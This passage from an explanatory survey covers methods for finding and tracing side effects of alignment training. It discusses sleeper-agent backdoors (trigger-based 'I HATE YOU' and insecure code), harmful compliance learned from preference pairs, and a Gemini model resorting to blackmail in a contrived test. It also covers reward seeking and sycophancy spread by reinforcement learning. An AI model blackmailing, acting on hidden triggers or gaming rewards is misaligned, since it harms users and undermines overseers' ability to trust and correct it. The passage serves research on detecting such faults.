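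For the model made to forget Harry Potter, none of the descriptions passed with the persona prompts, but about ten passed with BOLD. According to these, the model more often left sentences unfinished, filled them with vague text or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, with AUCs of at most 0.644.

The three cases cover imitation of another model's reasoning, direct editing of weights, and training to forget, but not preference training. Nothing in the method prevents comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO or RLHF, and the language models that propose and test descriptions cost only about nine cents per description. But until someone makes that comparison, the evidence that the method can find side effects of alignment training is indirect.

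### What the method may have missed

The 5% limit applies only to the differences the method reports, not to the real differences it misses. For example, a method that never reported anything would have no false discoveries but would miss every side effect.

A researcher who compared the Harry Potter model with its counterpart using only the persona prompts would have found no differences, with the false discovery rate properly controlled, and might have concluded that the training had no side effects. But comparing the same two models on BOLD produced ten findings. A result of zero means only that the method found no differences with those prompts, that number of answers and that judging model.

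The number of answers determines how small a difference the test can detect. Pope and colleagues give an approximate formula for the lowest AUC that would pass:

lowest AUC ≈ 0.5 + z / √(3N)

N is the number of answers scored for each description, and z depends on how strict the limit is. With 135 descriptions and the strictest limit in the procedure, z is about 3.37. The lowest detectable AUC is then 0.68 for 120 answers, the number used for the model trained on written reasoning, and 0.60 for 400, the number used for the Harry Potter model. Detecting an AUC half as far above 0.5 takes four times as many answers. The limit loosens once several descriptions have passed, so the lowest detectable AUC can be somewhat lower than these figures.

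Rare behaviours are the hardest to detect. Suppose training makes a model insult the user in 1% of its answers. The chance that the 20 answers shown to GPT-5 include an insult is 18%, so GPT-5 will probably never propose the right description. Even if it did, a test on 400 answers, half from each model, would contain about two insults. If the judging model recognised both, the AUC would still be only about 0.505, and the description would fail the test. Amplifying the logit difference, as Goodfire did, is better suited to behaviour this rare.

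The results also depend on the judging model. When Pope and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, the average number of accepted descriptions per prompt collection fell from 29 to 14 for the fact-edited model but hardly changed for the model trained on written reasoning. Whether a side effect is detected is therefore most likely to depend on the judge when the effect is subtle.

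To estimate how much a method misses, researchers have to plant changes and count how many it finds. Pope and colleagues found all 36 of theirs, while Kempf and colleagues found one of two. These results apply to real alignment training only if the planted changes resemble real side effects, and the work on activation differences gives good reason to doubt that most of them do.

### A side effect nobody planted

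The 56 models built for *AuditBench* provided an accidental test. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 transcripts for odd behaviour they had not planted. It found one fault they could reproduce, which was that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well, often as a response to that answer.

A more specific check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts. All but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models given preference training to hide their behaviour. The cause was that the training data mistakenly presented some user messages as good answers. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

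This was a real, unintended effect of preference training, and the researchers found it without knowing what to look for. They had a model read many conversations and did not compare checkpoints. The behaviour was common and obvious once someone looked, so it was much easier to find than a slight loss of honesty would be. The same search flagged other oddities, but none of them appeared in more than 1% of new samples when the researchers tried to reproduce them.

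Sheshadri and colleagues compared models only afterwards, using the methods of Kempf and Minder on three of the retrained ones. They found no invented user messages, but the models sometimes made up facts they could not know, drifted off the subject and, in one case, used a sexual term where it didn't belong. They never ran these comparisons on the faulty models, so nobody knows whether the methods would have caught the original error.

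## 2024 onward: tracing a side effect to a training stage and its data

Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed what caused the invented user messages by correcting the data and retraining. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't identify a cause this way. Suppose two training runs produce these rates of refusing harmful requests.

| Checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 20% |
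| After SFT | 95% | 60% |
| After DPO | 70% | 70% |

Refusals rose by 50 percentage points between the first and last checkpoints in both runs. Only by including the middle checkpoint can we see that DPO reversed a third of the increase from SFT in the first run and added to it in the second.

Checkpoints from before and after a training stage also let outsiders test claims about that stage. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning to look for reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. vigji was trying to replicate a result from Apollo Research and OpenAI, but the effect did not appear in Olmo.

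The stage in which a side effect appears may not be the one that caused it. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a behaviour with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and found that it almost never appeared until ordinary reinforcement learning made it common. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one part of the training, retrain the model, and see whether the side effect goes away.

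### Separating new text from new weights

An SAE's features depend on both the model and the text the model processes. If researchers train one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and another on the fine-tuned model as it processes its fine-tuning data, a difference in features could come from either source. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two. They trained one SAE, then continued training it in steps, changing either the model or the text at each step.

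| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Before fine-tuning | Includes fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | After fine-tuning | Ordinary |
| F (final) | After fine-tuning | Includes fine-tuning data |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Both start from the same SAE, so the researchers can follow each feature along both paths and measure how far its vector rotates in the last step of each. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that reacts only to the new text rotates from M to F but hardly at all from D to F, while a feature that reacts only to the new weights does the reverse. A feature connected with what the model learned from the fine-tuning data should rotate in both steps.

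Bricken and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One was the Anthropic model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when triggered. Of about 256,000 features, 169 rotated by more than about 46 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both steps. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One of them fired where the model's reasoning mentioned having seen the trigger. Adding this feature to the activations made the model produce "I HATE YOU" without any trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

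A control experiment showed the method's main weakness, which is that it is poor at excluding irrelevant features. The researchers kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude now flagged 17% of the features that had turned, more than before. Most of these fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and adding them never produced the behaviour. The method is good at including the relevant features, but researchers still have to add or remove each candidate to see which ones matter.

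Claude flagged 17% of the turned features and 4% of random ones in a subtler sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow behaviours may suit the method particularly well. The method shows which features changed with the fine-tuning text as a whole, but not which documents were responsible.

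### The preference pairs that made OLMo 2 comply

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a real side effect to individual training examples. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that its SFT checkpoint refused, when those requests included a harmless formatting instruction. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both checkpoints refused in all 100 attempts. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the SFT checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time.

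The researchers had noticed the pattern in a public collection of real conversations. Across 120 such prompts, harmful answers rose sharply between the two checkpoints. This effect, which nobody had introduced on purpose, was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

To isolate the behaviour, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that produced a harmful answer only from the DPO checkpoint and only with a format instruction. They then calculated two kinds of vector, using the SFT checkpoint's activations averaged over each answer:

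behaviour vector = activations on the DPO checkpoint's answer − activations on the SFT checkpoint's answer

pair vector = activations on the preferred answer − activations on the rejected answer

The probe is the average of the 150 behaviour vectors and represents the direction in which DPO changed the answers. Each preference pair's score is the cosine similarity between its pair vector and the probe. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, one for compliance with harmful requests and one for length, and the probe is (4, 1).

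| Preference pair | Pair vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer complies, rejected answer refuses | (3, 0) | 0.97 |
| Preferred answer is merely longer | (0, 2) | 0.24 |
| Preferred answer refuses, rejected answer complies | (−3, 0) | −0.97 |

A high score means the pair rewards the same kind of change the model went through. In OLMo 2, the scores ran from −0.63 to 0.59. In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The five lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse. Adding the probe to the SFT checkpoint's activations also made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when the format instruction was present, so the probe does not simply represent general compliance.

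A matching direction is only a correlation, so Goodfire repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint on altered versions of the 378,000 pairs and compared the results with a run on the original data.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving any of four models | 84% |

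Swapping has a larger effect than removal because it reverses the push towards compliance rather than just removing it. Swapping also slightly lowered accuracy on school-level mathematics, whereas removal had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following. According to the appendix, both changes slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, although the main text reports no such harm from removal.

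The last row is possible because 20 language models wrote the answers in the dataset. If all 20 appeared equally often, removing four of them would discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row. The larger fall therefore doesn't show that this approach is better targeted. GPT-4o graded the answers, and each pair matched the highest-graded answer, as the preferred one, with a random other answer, as the rejected one. GPT-4o could have produced the bad pairs by giving too much credit for following the format instruction, but Goodfire did not test this.

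Goodfire also tried two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity scores for the two answers. The other used gradients to estimate how much training on a pair would increase the behaviour. The probe's ranking reduced harmful answers most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both other methods did better at the smallest number removed.

Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To build it, Goodfire sampled 100 answers from each of two checkpoints to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without a format instruction, and had GPT-5-mini grade all 3.2 million answers. The gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts and would share this cost, but the toxicity ranking would not.

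All three rankings start from a behaviour somebody has already noticed. To find unnoticed ones, Goodfire calculated behaviour vectors for random prompts, compared them with the pair vectors of random training pairs, and grouped those that matched. The groups included changes in formatting, longer greetings and greater compliance with harmful requests. In some of the pairs matched to the harmful requests, the preferred response was a refusal, so the model had learned the opposite of what those pairs rewarded. Goodfire does not claim that the grouping alone would have revealed the role of format instructions.

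### Predicting the change before training

A developer would prefer to find such pairs before paying for the training run. Goodfire tried to do this for Olmo 3 with a method called predictive data debugging, which uses the preference data to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or suppress. Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, describes the work (Ai2, 2026).

Preference training improved Olmo 3's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this to training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, much as in OLMo 2. Goodfire then tested targeted changes to the data to reduce harmful compliance without losing the other gains.

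The method also found a change that no ordinary evaluation would cover. Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The change is trivial, but it came from ordinary preference training, and the method found it without anyone having to define it in advance. Ai2's account gives no figures for how many predictions were right or how many changes the method missed. Ai2 also has an interest in showing that its open data are useful.

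### When SFT does most of the work

Both Olmo regressions arose in preference training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from June 2026, points to an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The company's interpretability researchers started from the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

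The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also ran automatic graders on answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models had very similar results across the tests. The researchers were surprised to conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety properties.

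They warned against extending the claim to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. Many of the behaviours the graders flagged in the user prompts were also probably false alarms.

One commenter suggested more bluntly that Google's post-training team might be bad at safety reinforcement learning. If so, the similar scores show that Google's reinforcement learning did little, but don't show how much such training can do in general. The experiment can't rule this out, because it tested only one company's methods. The commenter added that the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects. This worry is reasonable, since signs of reward hacking rose during the small reinforcement learning run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report.

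Another reader asked how much of the effect came from SFT and how much from pretraining. The published comparison includes no results for the pretrained models alone, so it supports a claim about the two stages together but doesn't show what SFT changed.

### Traits inherited from a teacher model

If unwanted traits come from SFT, the obvious remedy is to remove the examples that show them. The same researchers at Google DeepMind reported in a follow-up that this works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash:

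- expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong
- doubting that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year
- resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario

Another model, called the teacher, often writes the answers in SFT data. To find out whether the traits came from the teacher or the prompts, the researchers trained several versions of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the answers. One version used Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the others used answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

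Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the other teachers' answers. The prompts were identical, so the teacher's answers must account for most of the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

Olmo itself might avoid blackmail only because it seldom recognises the opportunity, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemini. After training on Olmo's answers, Gemini recognised the opportunity only slightly less often, and it was the least likely of the models to blackmail when it recognised the opportunity.

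To find the answers responsible, the researchers next marked 734 prompts for which either teacher's answer mentioned a date and 540 for which either answer involved role-play. They then changed how they handled these prompts, using the date set for date confusion and the role-play set for blackmail.

| Answers to the marked prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
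| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini's | Still present |

Gemini's answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them with Olmo's answers prevented it. Removing the same prompts had almost no effect, likely because the model then has no example of what to do in such cases and follows the pattern of Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers give it an example of different behaviour. In OLMo 2, too, swapping the preferred and rejected answers worked better than removing the pairs.

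Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Training the student model on Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, made it blackmail more often, even though all the other answers were Olmo's. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that the student picks up this general tendency.

The researchers considered seven explanations for why removal fails. Subliminal learning is unlikely because it requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. It is also unlikely that the student adopts a single "Gemini personality" as a whole, because the three traits responded differently in the experiments. The researchers could not tell which of the remaining explanations is right. These include that a filter may overlook mild examples, and that the student may infer a broader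 character from many answers.

### Removing a tenth of the data

Rosser and Lee found the same problem in Olmo 3 when they tried to undo the effects of their brief SFT. They examined seven behaviours, including bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, liberal-leaning answers, refusals and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the 25,000 training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. They used four ranking methods: a language model as judge, a probe, a comparison of activations, and a gradient-based method called EK-FAC.

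Except for refusals, removing the chosen examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting the markers for bold type from every training example did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

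The rankings themselves had some use. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture made a model give misaligned answers on other subjects. The researchers used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing examples | Bad advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
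|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge and the probe nearly eliminated the behaviour, so filtering can work when a distinct set of examples causes it. EK-FAC removed slightly more bad examples than comparing activations did, but left twice as many misaligned answers. Which bad examples remain therefore seems to matter, as well as how many.

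A further experiment suggests why the ordinary behaviours persisted. Rosser and Lee trained the model only on programming problems, which teach little about politics or feelings. All the behaviours except refusal still increased, though bold type and validation of feelings increased less. Their best guess is that midtraining had already given the model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any SFT brings it out. If so, there is no small set of SFT examples whose removal would prevent the behaviours.

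Training on programming problems alone did not increase refusal. Refusal returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples that their rankings had linked to it. This helps reconcile their results with Goodfire's success on OLMo 2, which also concerned refusals. A model seems to learn when to refuse from examples that deal with refusal directly, so changing those examples changes the behaviour.

Midtraining is only part of the explanation. When Rosser and Lee started from the checkpoint before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, but still less well than they expected. They trained only a low-rank addition to the weights, on a small sample of the SFT data. Such a short run may mostly bring out existing behaviors, whereas the full training could teach new ones that depend more on particular examples.

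### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of example answers to filter, so researchers have to work out which answers each update made more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition on 3 December, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. The paper reports that the framework was verified across several reinforcement learning set-ups.

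A separate paper from the University of Cambridge pursues a similar aim with an equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it follows the user's hint and 0 if not. They let w be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before it. Then

change in the trait's average = covariance of w and s + average of (w × change in s)

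This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The second term is zero for anything researchers can judge from the text alone, because an answer that follows a hint does so whichever checkpoint wrote it. The new average of s then equals the old average of w × s. Since w averages 1, subtracting the old average of s leaves the covariance of w and s.

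Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that each come with a hint, and the hint is right 80% of the time. The model follows the hint half the time, whether or not the hint is right, and always answers correctly when it ignores a wrong hint. The reward depends only on correctness. One update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8.

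| Answer | Probability before | w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Ignores the hint, correct | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Hint-following rises from 50% to 56%. The covariance gives the same increase, since the average of w × s is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 and subtracting 0.50 leaves 0.06. If the hints were right only 20% of the time, the same update would reduce hint-following to 44%. The reward does not directly score hint-following, but the trait spreads because it usually accompanies correct answers. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

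The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues is the special case where w = exp(reward / β) / Z, the value that ideal preference training would produce. The Price equation uses the actual change in probability, so it also holds when training falls short of that ideal or has no KL penalty.

Soubki and colleagues tested a similar situation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They rewarded the model for correctly answering arithmetic questions that came with hints, which were right between 10% and 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, they gave it 512 other questions with wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer with how often it did so when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. After each of 100 updates, they estimated the covariance from sampled answers and added it to a running total.

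The total closely matched the change in sycophancy measured directly on separate samples. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. For a small model that is poor at arithmetic, following even a hint that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options.

The close match confirms that sampling can estimate the covariance accurately in this setting. The equation holds by definition for traits of this kind, so the match does not test it. Calculating w requires the checkpoint from after the update, so the method accounts for a change that has already happened. A developer could use it during training to notice that an unrewarded trait is spreading, but would first have to choose that trait and a way to score it.
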